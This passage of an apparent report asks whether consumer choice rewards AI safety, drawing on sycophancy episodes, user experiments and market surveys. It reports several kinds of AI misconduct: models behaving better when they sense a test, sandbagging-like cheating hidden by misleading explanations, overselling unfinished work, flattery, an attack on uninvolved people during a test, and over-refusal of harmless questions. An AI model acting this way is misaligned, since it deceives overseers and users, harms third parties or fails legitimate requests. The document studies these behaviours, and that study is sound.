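Models sometimes act differently when they suspect they are being tested, and Anthropic looked for such cases in Mythos 5.2 using tools that read the model's internal activity. A second model scored each transcript. In 43% of them, it judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave almost no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

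Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that training may just have taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. A trustworthy label for consumers needs an agreed measurement, and there isn't one yet for concealed misalignment.

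### Visible conduct as a clue to hidden safety

Users might still be able to infer hidden safety differences from an assistant's visible behaviour. An assistant that admits its mistakes to users may also be more honest when nobody is checking, much as a restaurant with clean tables is more likely to have a clean kitchen. If so, users could favour the more candid assistant without reading system cards or waiting for a disaster, and developers would have a reason to train for candour.

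How much users learn about safety from an assistant's visible behavior depends on how often unsafe systems behave the same way. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that an assistant is safe in ways they cannot see. If 80% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones readily admit mistakes, seeing the assistant do so should raise the user's estimate to 67%. If 80% of both kinds readily admit mistakes, the estimate should stay at 50%.

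Market pressure could narrow the gap between the two percentages. Once customers reward visible candour, every developer has a reason to train for it, including those that neglect everything else. Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a signal separates good types from bad ones only if the bad ones must give up more to send it. Any developer gives up very little when its model apologises politely. It risks more when the model admits that a long task has failed, because the user may be disappointed and try a rival, but a careless developer with a capable model could accept that risk too.

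A small experiment shows that a model's good behaviour can be misleading. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tasks that created an incentive to cheat. On one of them, the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line had barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

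Across all the tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next best model, and at first it looked remarkably honest. But peralice found that in some of the cheating attempts, it described its solution using slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid what the code really did. A user who read the explanation but not the code would have been wrongly reassured. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

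What an assistant says about right and wrong can also be a poor guide to how it will act. During a test by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often went ahead with an attack even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

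Customers might do better to watch what a developer gives up for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the company made several choices within a year that helped safety and hurt its business. His list, as reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes aggressive filtering of biology questions, the delay of its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, whose own list included Anthropic's decision to drop a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were under control. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of those choices.

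Sacrifices like these are harder to imitate than a candid tone, since a developer that cared only about revenue would have less reason to make them. But they are better evidence of a developer's intentions than of its success, because a company can want a safe model, sacrifice a lot for it and still fail to notice that training has gone wrong.

Users learn more from an assistant's bad conduct than from its good conduct, because developers have every reason to stop it from inventing test results or claiming to have finished work it has not done. A user who catches it doing either has found a problem that the developer could not or did not fix. Users can check for this by comparing an assistant's report with the file it produced. Those who do the most demanding work are the most likely to find such problems, which Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes as more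 common and more visible on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. The paper also reports that OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, oversold its work less than Anthropic's models did, but was less competent on such tasks. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and short emails would have little chance of noticing either difference.

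## When users prefer the less safe behaviour

People who can tell two assistants apart may still choose the less safe one. The formula for revenue at stake treats a safety difference as a reason for users to leave the riskier assistant. If users enjoy the riskier behaviour, r is in effect negative. A developer that corrects the behaviour loses customers, and competition pushes other developers towards it. Sycophancy is the best-studied example. Users enjoy flattery immediately, but the harm often comes later or falls on somebody else.

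### How approval shapes a model

Users' preferences affect an assistant through its training, long before anyone cancels a subscription. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it, based partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

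A modest change in the weight given to approval can change which answer earns the higher reward in training. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total reward and accuracy the rest, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.81. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.83 to 0.78, and although nobody asked for flattery, training pushes the model towards it.

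User approval also matters when the developer decides what to release. In an A/B test, some users get a new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups' ratings and usage. Return rates, the share of people who come back each day or week, had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A company spokesperson told the reporters that people return because ChatGPT is useful.

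People may also return because they have become dependent. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more. In either case, anyone who measures satisfaction by return rate would count these users as satisfied.

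### The update that won its test

In spring 2025, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of a version staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, whereas three employees told the New York Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released HH because users in the tests had liked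 it. The company had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished on 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses and praising absurd ideas. When one jokingly asked whether to open a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI later concluded that several changes had together caused the problem, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped weaken the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

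Public complaints, a form of voice, brought about this reversal. OpenAI acted within three days, too soon for many monthly subscriptions to lapse, and neither account mentions a loss of customers.

But after the complaints, OpenAI removed only the flattery that people found ridiculous. It went back to GG, a version from late March, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in or around this period. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some people with delusions used ChatGPT for many hours every day, so they would have looked like some of its most loyal customers in the company's usage figures.

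### A safer model that seemed cold

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, compared the two models. They found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises.

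Many users wanted the old model back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others complained that the change had disrupted their work, or suspected that OpenAI was sending their questions to cheaper models. Three days after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back.

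In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

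This is direct evidence that a developer under competitive pressure saw a safer model as a commercial problem. It is weaker evidence that users disliked the safety itself, because GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in style, and OpenAI had removed users' choice of models at the same time. OpenAI also had reasons to keep the safety improvements, including five wrongful-death lawsuits. But a target for daily users encourages a company to focus on people who might leave, Spence's marginal customers, and some of them seem to have missed GPT-4o's warmth.

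Pressure rose further in December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman had declared a "code red" and delayed other projects to improve ChatGPT. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* summarised a Wall Street Journal story saying that he wanted "better use of user signals". Such data had contributed to HH, although OpenAI had since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

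OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from its admirers had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 users remained, but it assumed a daily audience of only 100 million, so the true number was probably several times larger. Users had to select GPT-4o themselves, so the figure leaves out those who preferred it but stayed with the default. Still, OpenAI was willing to disappoint its most attached users once they were a small group.

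### Experiments with flattering assistants

HH and GPT-5 each differed from their predecessors in many ways, so we can't tell from either episode how much users like flattery in particular. Researchers have tested this by giving similar groups of people assistants that differ mainly in how much they agree with the user.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, on average. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of their conduct.

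After one eight-round conversation, people who had received approval were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the assistant's answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Their trust in its competence was 8% higher, and their trust in its integrity 9% higher.

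Participants did not necessarily see this as a choice between flattery and honesty. In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), those who had talked to the flattering assistant called it objective or fair about as often as the other participants said this of theirs. That version also reports that the researchers had instructed the other assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants may have been in the right, and few people would return to an adviser that always condemned them.

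Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

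Although a majority chose flattery, 45.4% chose something else, and in an open market a rival could profit by serving them. But a developer that has to pick one default for everybody would tend to favour the majority's choice, and so would a rival hoping to replace the market leader.

Flattery also kept its appeal for as long as Ibrahim and colleagues measured it. They assigned 1,364 people to one of the three kinds of assistant or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks. People with the flattering one felt increasingly understood by it, and consistently found it more helpful than the others found theirs. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Someone who finds their friends a little less satisfying is unlikely to blame a chatbot, so customers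 would rarely punish a developer for this harm. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the assistants, but participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, so their persistence is a poor guide to what paying customers would do.

More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions: one told it to put accuracy first, two made it more or less sycophantic, and one left its ordinary behaviour unchanged. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

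Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary version averaged 4.41 and 4.26. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. The ordinary model already agreed with users often, so competition may have brought flattery close to the level people like best, and a developer would gain little by adding more. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants to improve emails they had written, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

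People may have disliked the accuracy-first version because it disagreed with them or because it sounded curt. The distinction matters commercially because a developer could fix a curt tone without giving up accuracy. Naveed and Fain could not separate the two explanations, but the other experiments suggest that agreement itself appeals to people. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three of their assistants the same instructions on tone. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in one experiment. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on whether people wanted to use the assistant again, but agreement did.

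### Training models to win over an audience

Competition for approval may also teach models to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. A model wrote competing versions of each text, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. They instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check the texts for false or misleading claims.

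The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the model no better than before training.

| Task | Model | Win rate against its untrained self | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
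| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Each row compares success and deception for the same model and training method, which the paper's abstract does not always do. Deception rose in five of the six rows. The clearest case is Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation nearly tripled. But Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly increased sales. So deception often rose alongside success, but did not necessarily cause it.

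Some of the changes are also small. El and Zou ran the check for misleading claims three times, and in two of those runs Llama's sales pitches were misleading at the same rate before and after training, 2.54%. The results also depended on the audience. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of personal biographies, the average change in election disinformation was zero.

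Real people shared at least some of the simulated audience's tastes. In 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, they said that the trained Llama's product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. But neither they nor the simulated customers received the product. One trained model's pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the information the model was given did not mention the material. A real buyer could return the case and write an angry review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims. Their set-up is closer to a market for credence goods, where buyers never find out whether such claims are true, than to the market for watch cases.

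### When users are right to complain

Users sometimes reject a cautious assistant because it is a bad product. OpenAI admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast version of its model, sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely and could sound preachy on sensitive subjects. It also irritated people by telling them to take a breath or assuring them that they were not broken, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, according to Data Phoenix. On 3 March 2026 the company made GPT-5.3 Instant the default, with fewer refusals and disclaimers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026).

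Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, harms users. If 1,000 people ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and one of them wants to hurt somebody, an assistant that refuses to answer fails the other 999, including parents whose child has just swallowed some tablets. Competition is working as it should if customers leave that assistant for one that answers.

But customers would put the same pressure on developers to drop a refusal that was worth making. Hundreds of people can complain that the assistant would not help them, while a person whom the refusal saved from poisoning will probably never know about it. A developer that relies on complaints and cancellations will hear far more about the drawbacks of caution than about its benefits, so it needs some other way to decide which refusals to keep.

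Safety and quality often coincide. Programmers want an assistant that admits when its code has failed, and the GPT-5 advice that psychiatrists praised was more useful as well as safer. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. People may reward something different in a conversation, but their stated wishes could matter more when they choose a subscription than when they press a thumbs-up button.

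Developers also have a commercial reason to look beyond immediate approval. A shop owner who expands because an assistant praised a poor business plan may lose money and stop trusting the assistant. HH pleased users in a short test but annoyed many of them within days of its release. If users generally tire of flattery, a developer that measured retention over a year would train for candour even if it had no concern for safety. The experiments do not settle whether users tire of it, because none lasted longer than three weeks, and people with the flattering assistant showed no sign of tiring of it in that time.

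## How people discover an assistant and come to trust it

A user who would prefer a more candid or careful assistant has to hear of one, try it, and find it good enough to rely on before they can switch. A developer earns nothing from people who never get that far, however safe its product is. Someone who has never opened Claude, for example, can't compare it with ChatGPT from experience, so OpenAI has little reason to fear losing them to Anthropic.

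In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Jennifer Zou (2026) measured how many people get through each stage. Zou works at Profound, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults from the online panel Prolific. All of them knew of AI assistants, and nearly all had used one in the past month. AI users are younger and better educated than other adults, so Zou estimated their demographics from census data and published rates of AI use, then weighted the answers to match. Weighting the answers to match all adults instead would have lowered the share of people whose main assistant is ChatGPT from 58% to 52%.

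A person's main assistant is the one that handles most of their tasks.

| Assistant | Had heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% |

Claude loses most of its potential users after they hear of it. About 43% of those who knew of Claude had used it in the past month, and 21% of those users made it their main assistant. For ChatGPT, the figures are 87% and 68%. If Claude were as well known as ChatGPT and nothing else changed, its share of main users would rise only from 7% to about 9%. If instead 87% of those who knew of Claude used it, its share would rise to 14%. If only the last rate changed, and 68% of Claude's users made it their main assistant, its share would rise to 23%. These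 estimates are generous because people who have not yet tried Claude are probably less interested in it.

Zou's respondents also seem to know Claude better than most people do. YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) puts awareness of Claude at 59.3% between February and July, against 94.3% for ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 6% of all American adults used Claude in February. That is about one chatbot user in eight, compared with one in three in Zou's sample. Growth may explain part of the gap. TV Technology's *Comscore’s New AI Intelligence Report Shows Massive Growth for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's desktop conversations rose almost twentyfold between October 2025 and March 2026, to 22 million, but ChatGPT still had 244 million.

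A rival can also win some of a person's tasks without becoming their main assistant. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. This was most common among people whose main assistant was Claude (51%, from only about 140 respondents) and least common among those whose main assistant was Gemini (38%). Claude was the first choice for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Because users can check code, this success is weak evidence of whether they would seek out an assistant for qualities they cannot see.

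### How people hear about assistants

*Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (Thinks Insight & Strategy, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 4,000 people, conducted for four British regulators. Those who knew of any AI tool had most often heard about such tools on social media (30%), followed by their own internet searches (28%), the news (27%), friends or family (23%), online advertising (20%) and colleagues (13%). At that time, 75% of people had heard of ChatGPT and 10% had heard of Claude.

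Thinks Insight & Strategy interviewed 58 people who used assistants to look things up for *Exploring consumers' search behaviours* (2025), a report written for Britain's competition authority. The vast majority had heard of ChatGPT first, tried it first and kept using it. One woman said, "I exclusively use ChatGPT and I don't know why." Many had tried other assistants, but only the most engaged users regularly chose between them according to the task.

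Most users also don't cite quality as a reason for choosing an assistant. *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, a September 2025 survey of 4,189 British adults by the consumer group Which?, found that the most common reason for taking up any of the tools was that it was free. Among ChatGPT's users, 46% said they chose it because it was well known and 37% because they were curious. Among Copilot's users, 34% said they had already used it at work. About a quarter of Gemini and Meta AI users said it was the default in an app they were using. Between 19% and 29% of each tool's users mentioned the quality of its results, and none of the leading reasons concerned safety. Which? asked about searching for information, so people who need an assistant for demanding work might answer differently.

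Word of mouth favours whichever assistant is already popular. If a person asks three friends, who each independently recommend their main assistant, Zou's shares give a 93% chance that at least one recommends ChatGPT and a 20% chance that at least one recommends Claude. Friends' habits are not independent, so Claude would do much better in some circles, such as among programmers. Friends also recommend what they have seen work. One interviewee learned of ChatGPT from a friend who had used it for wedding invitations. Such use is a good reason to try ChatGPT, but it isn't evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in a crisis.

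Advertising can introduce a rival assistant to people whose friends all use the market leader. In Britain, the share of people who preferred Gemini rose from 7% in March 2026 to 11.4% in July, a period that included an eight-week marketing campaign by Google, according to the technology news site DIGIT. YouGov, which collected the figures, did not attribute the rise to any particular campaign. In the United States, Gemini gained 6.8 points between February and July and Claude gained 0.8, while ChatGPT lost 5.9.

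Phillip Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information* (1974) that heavy advertising can itself be a sign of quality, because it is most profitable for sellers whose customers come back. This applies only to qualities that customers discover through use, so it doesn't cover aspects of safety that users can't observe.

Employers introduce people to assistants they might never have tried. A man interviewed for the competition authority had avoided ChatGPT because he worried about AI replacing people at work. After his employer offered training, he used it often in his job and then at home, for letters and travel plans. Zou found that only 28% of Copilot's paying users paid for it themselves, compared with 79% of ChatGPT's. An employer that chose its software carefully could therefore spread a safer assistant to people who had never thought about safety, and a careless employer could spread a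 less safe one.

App-store charts probably make sudden popularity last longer. They depend heavily on recent downloads, so a burst of publicity, like the one Claude got from the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT, can move an app up the chart, where more people see and download it. The British survey did not offer app stores as an answer, so their influence is hard to judge. A high position shows that many people are trying an app, but not whether they are satisfied with it or whether it is safe.

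### Whether use builds trust

Zou asked respondents which providers they trusted most. Of the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. Claude also beat Gemini, by 66% to 34%, and ChatGPT beat Gemini by 60% to 40%. The paper is inconsistent about whether these respondents had used both products or only ranked both, which matters because people can rank a product they have never used.

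Among Claude's users, 76% placed it in their top three for trust, compared with 41% of people who knew of Claude but did not use it. Zou concludes that challengers have to earn trust through use, whereas many non-users already trust ChatGPT (54%) and Gemini (60%) by the same measure. But ChatGPT's users were also 24 points more likely than its non-users to trust it, which puts them at about 78%. Users of Claude and ChatGPT therefore trust their own assistants about equally often, and Claude's disadvantage is mainly among people who do not use it.

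Claude's users may trust it more than non-users do because people who already trust a product are more likely to choose it, not because using it changed their minds. By Zou's figures, about 56% of people who had heard of Claude put it in their top three. If 58% of that group used Claude, and 23% of those who trusted it less did, the same gap of 76% to 41% would appear even if no one's opinion had changed. Zou acknowledges that the survey cannot separate the two explanations. The same problem affects Which?'s finding that 64% of frequent users trust AI search tools to at least a reasonable extent, against 31% of less frequent users.

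Disappointed customers may widen the gap further, since someone who tried Claude in the spring and gave up on it would count as a non-user in June. A British YouGov ranking avoids this problem by including former users. Claude's net satisfaction score was 56.2 and Gemini's was 46.5, according to Insurance Business' *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?*. This suggests that Claude's good standing does not come only from unhappy users leaving. But McIntyre's (2026) *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey* reports that in an American survey of 2,711 people in March 2026, Gemini scored 76 out of 100 for satisfaction, Copilot 74, and Claude and ChatGPT 73 each. People can be satisfied with an assistant they don't trust, but the American result gives little support to the idea that trying Claude is enough to win people over.

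In *The AI Trust Report*, Laughlin (2026) used Morning Consult polling to track average net trust in ten AI brands, meaning the share of Americans who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Net trust rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026, even though chatbot use kept growing. This suggests that use does not generally build trust, but Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with news of AI-related layoffs and of mental health and privacy incidents. Use may still have built trust in some people while the news reduced it in others.

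There is better evidence that experience can change trust. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to assistants, and people trusted the flattering one more after a single conversation. Many of the people interviewed for the competition authority also said they grew more confident in an assistant as it repeatedly did what they needed. This kind of trust can grow just as quickly in an assistant with weak safeguards.

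### The value of a familiar name

Most people have no opinion of the smaller developers. Laughlin found that 73% of American adults had no view on whether Anthropic could be trusted to do the right thing, compared with 47% for Gemini and 44% for OpenAI. Rankings that include people with no opinion therefore partly measure fame. When YouGov asked AI users which tools gave accurate information, Claude's net score was 14.4 among all AI users and 24.3 among those who had heard of it. ChatGPT's score among all AI users was 30.3.

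Google's name helps Gemini among people who have never used the assistant. In Japan, Google Search is the most trusted brand Morning Consult tracks, and Laughlin thinks this gives Gemini a structural advantage there. Google earned that trust over decades with a different product, so even if it is deserved, it is not evidence about Gemini's safeguards.

Public trust and expert grades agree only in part. xAI, which failed the Future of Life Institute's index in July, was the fifth most distrusted of nearly 3,200 brands among Americans who had heard of them, though this may reflect views of its owner, Elon Musk, as much as its safety record. Google DeepMind had the lowest grade of the three leading developers, yet net trust in Google's Gemini rose the most, by 6 points in the year to April 2026, while Anthropic gained 1.4 points and OpenAI lost 2.2.

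Distrust of the whole industry gives developers less reason to compete on safety. Only 13% of Americans told Morning Consult that AI companies sincerely wanted to limit the harm their products might do. Someone who thinks all the companies are equally careless has no safety reason to switch, and may avoid AI altogether. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of American adults do not use chatbots. Non-users most often gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. Roughly seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Some of the people who care most about these risks are therefore not customers any developer could lose.

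### What users would pay for privacy

More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained models on those conversations. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

Zou counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats. Knowing the training policy was associated with 0.34 more steps, and each extra point of concern on a five-point scale with 0.17 more. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves because they lack information, not because they are indifferent, but two extra points of concern were associated with the same increase as knowing the policy. People may also learn the policy when they look for privacy settings, so their knowledge could be partly a result of their caution.

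To put a price on privacy, Zou ran a choice experiment. Each person made six choices between two imaginary plans, with the option of rejecting both. The plans varied at random in their monthly price and in whether people reviewed conversations, whether the developer trained on them and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou modelled the appeal of a plan as

U = β₁ × review + β₂ × training + β₃ × sponsorship + β₄ × price + ε

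Each β measures how much a feature affects the plan's appeal, and ε covers everything else. Dividing a feature's β by the β for price gives the feature's value in dollars. Zou found that each extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, while a promise of no human review made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it. So the promise was worth about $11 a month.

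| Promise | Worth per month |
|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. These sums are large compared with the $20-a-year margin in the earlier example, but participants didn't have to pay them. Zou also left out the choices in which people rejected both plans, which probably removed some of the people least willing to pay. Zou stated each plan's practices as facts, but real customers have to find a company's promises and believe them.

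Zou priced only the handling of data, so the experiment doesn't show what people would pay for an assistant that is less likely to reinforce a delusion, help a fraudster or escape its developer's control. The results may even point to a conflict between privacy and other kinds of safety. Developers use human reviewers to investigate suspected misuse, so a plan that ruled out all human review would give customers the promise they valued most but could make it easier for some of them to harm other people.

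## What search engines and browsers show about defaults

A user who has heard of a safer assistant, and would like it, may still never switch. The best evidence on why people don't switch comes from search engines and web browsers. Rivals to Google and Chrome are free and take a minute or two to set up. Regulators have tried for more than 15 years to get people to consider these rivals, and economists have measured the results.

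### Four reasons for staying

People who keep the search engine or browser that came with their device may have any of four reasons:

- They prefer it, and would still prefer it if they knew the alternatives well.
- They would rather have another product, but not by enough to justify the switching cost.
- They are inattentive, so the question of switching never comes up.
- They have mistaken beliefs about the rivals, usually because they have not tried them.

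People who stay with a default out of preference, inattention or a mistaken belief about rivals look the same in usage figures, but they would respond differently if the product became worse or less safe. Those who prefer it would leave once a rival suited them better. Inattentive users would stay, and so would many of those who wrongly believe that the rivals are even worse.

A choice screen makes users pick a provider from a list. This removes most of the effort of switching and forces them to consider the choice, but it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs.

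### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used a field experiment to separate the four reasons. In March and April 2024 they recruited 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop or laptop computers, nearly all with Google. A browser extension recorded which search engine each person used. The results cover the 1,461 people who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months.

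The researchers assigned Google users at random to four groups:

- The control group received irrelevant advice about bookmarks.
- The active-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and the survey showed them how to set it.
- The default-change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody told them to change back afterwards.
- The paid-trial group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make an active choice as well.

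Requiring users to choose a search engine made almost no difference. Only 1.2% of Google users in the active-choice group switched to Bing, or about two people out of 149.

Trying Bing made a large difference. When offered $10, 58% of Google users switched, and 33% of those who switched kept Bing when the payments stopped and they had to choose again. People who accepted the money may have been keener on Bing from the start, so a fairer comparison includes everyone who was offered money. In the last week of the study, Bing had 22% of that group's searches, compared with 2.5% in the active-choice group. Of the people who stayed with Bing and answered an exit survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

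People differed in how strongly they preferred Google. Offering them $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share to 31% during the trial, while $25 raised it only to 74%. Many people were close to indifferent between the two, but a sizeable minority would not give up Google even for $25.

In the default-change group, 81% accepted the offer. Of these, 66% were still using Bing after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked people why they stayed, 38% said they wanted to keep Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. So roughly a fifth of those who accepted a two-day change were still using Bing two months later out of inertia.

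People who tried Bing also rated its privacy more favorably relative to Google's, although ordinary searching reveals very little about what Microsoft does with people's data. On the survey's scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), their average privacy rating rose from −0.61 to −0.14 after the $10 trial. Trying a safer assistant might likewise increase people's trust in its safety, but trying a less safe one that is pleasant to use might do the same.

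### Why a choice alone changes so little

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of how people choose. In simplified form, the share of people who use the rival of their default search engine is

share = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

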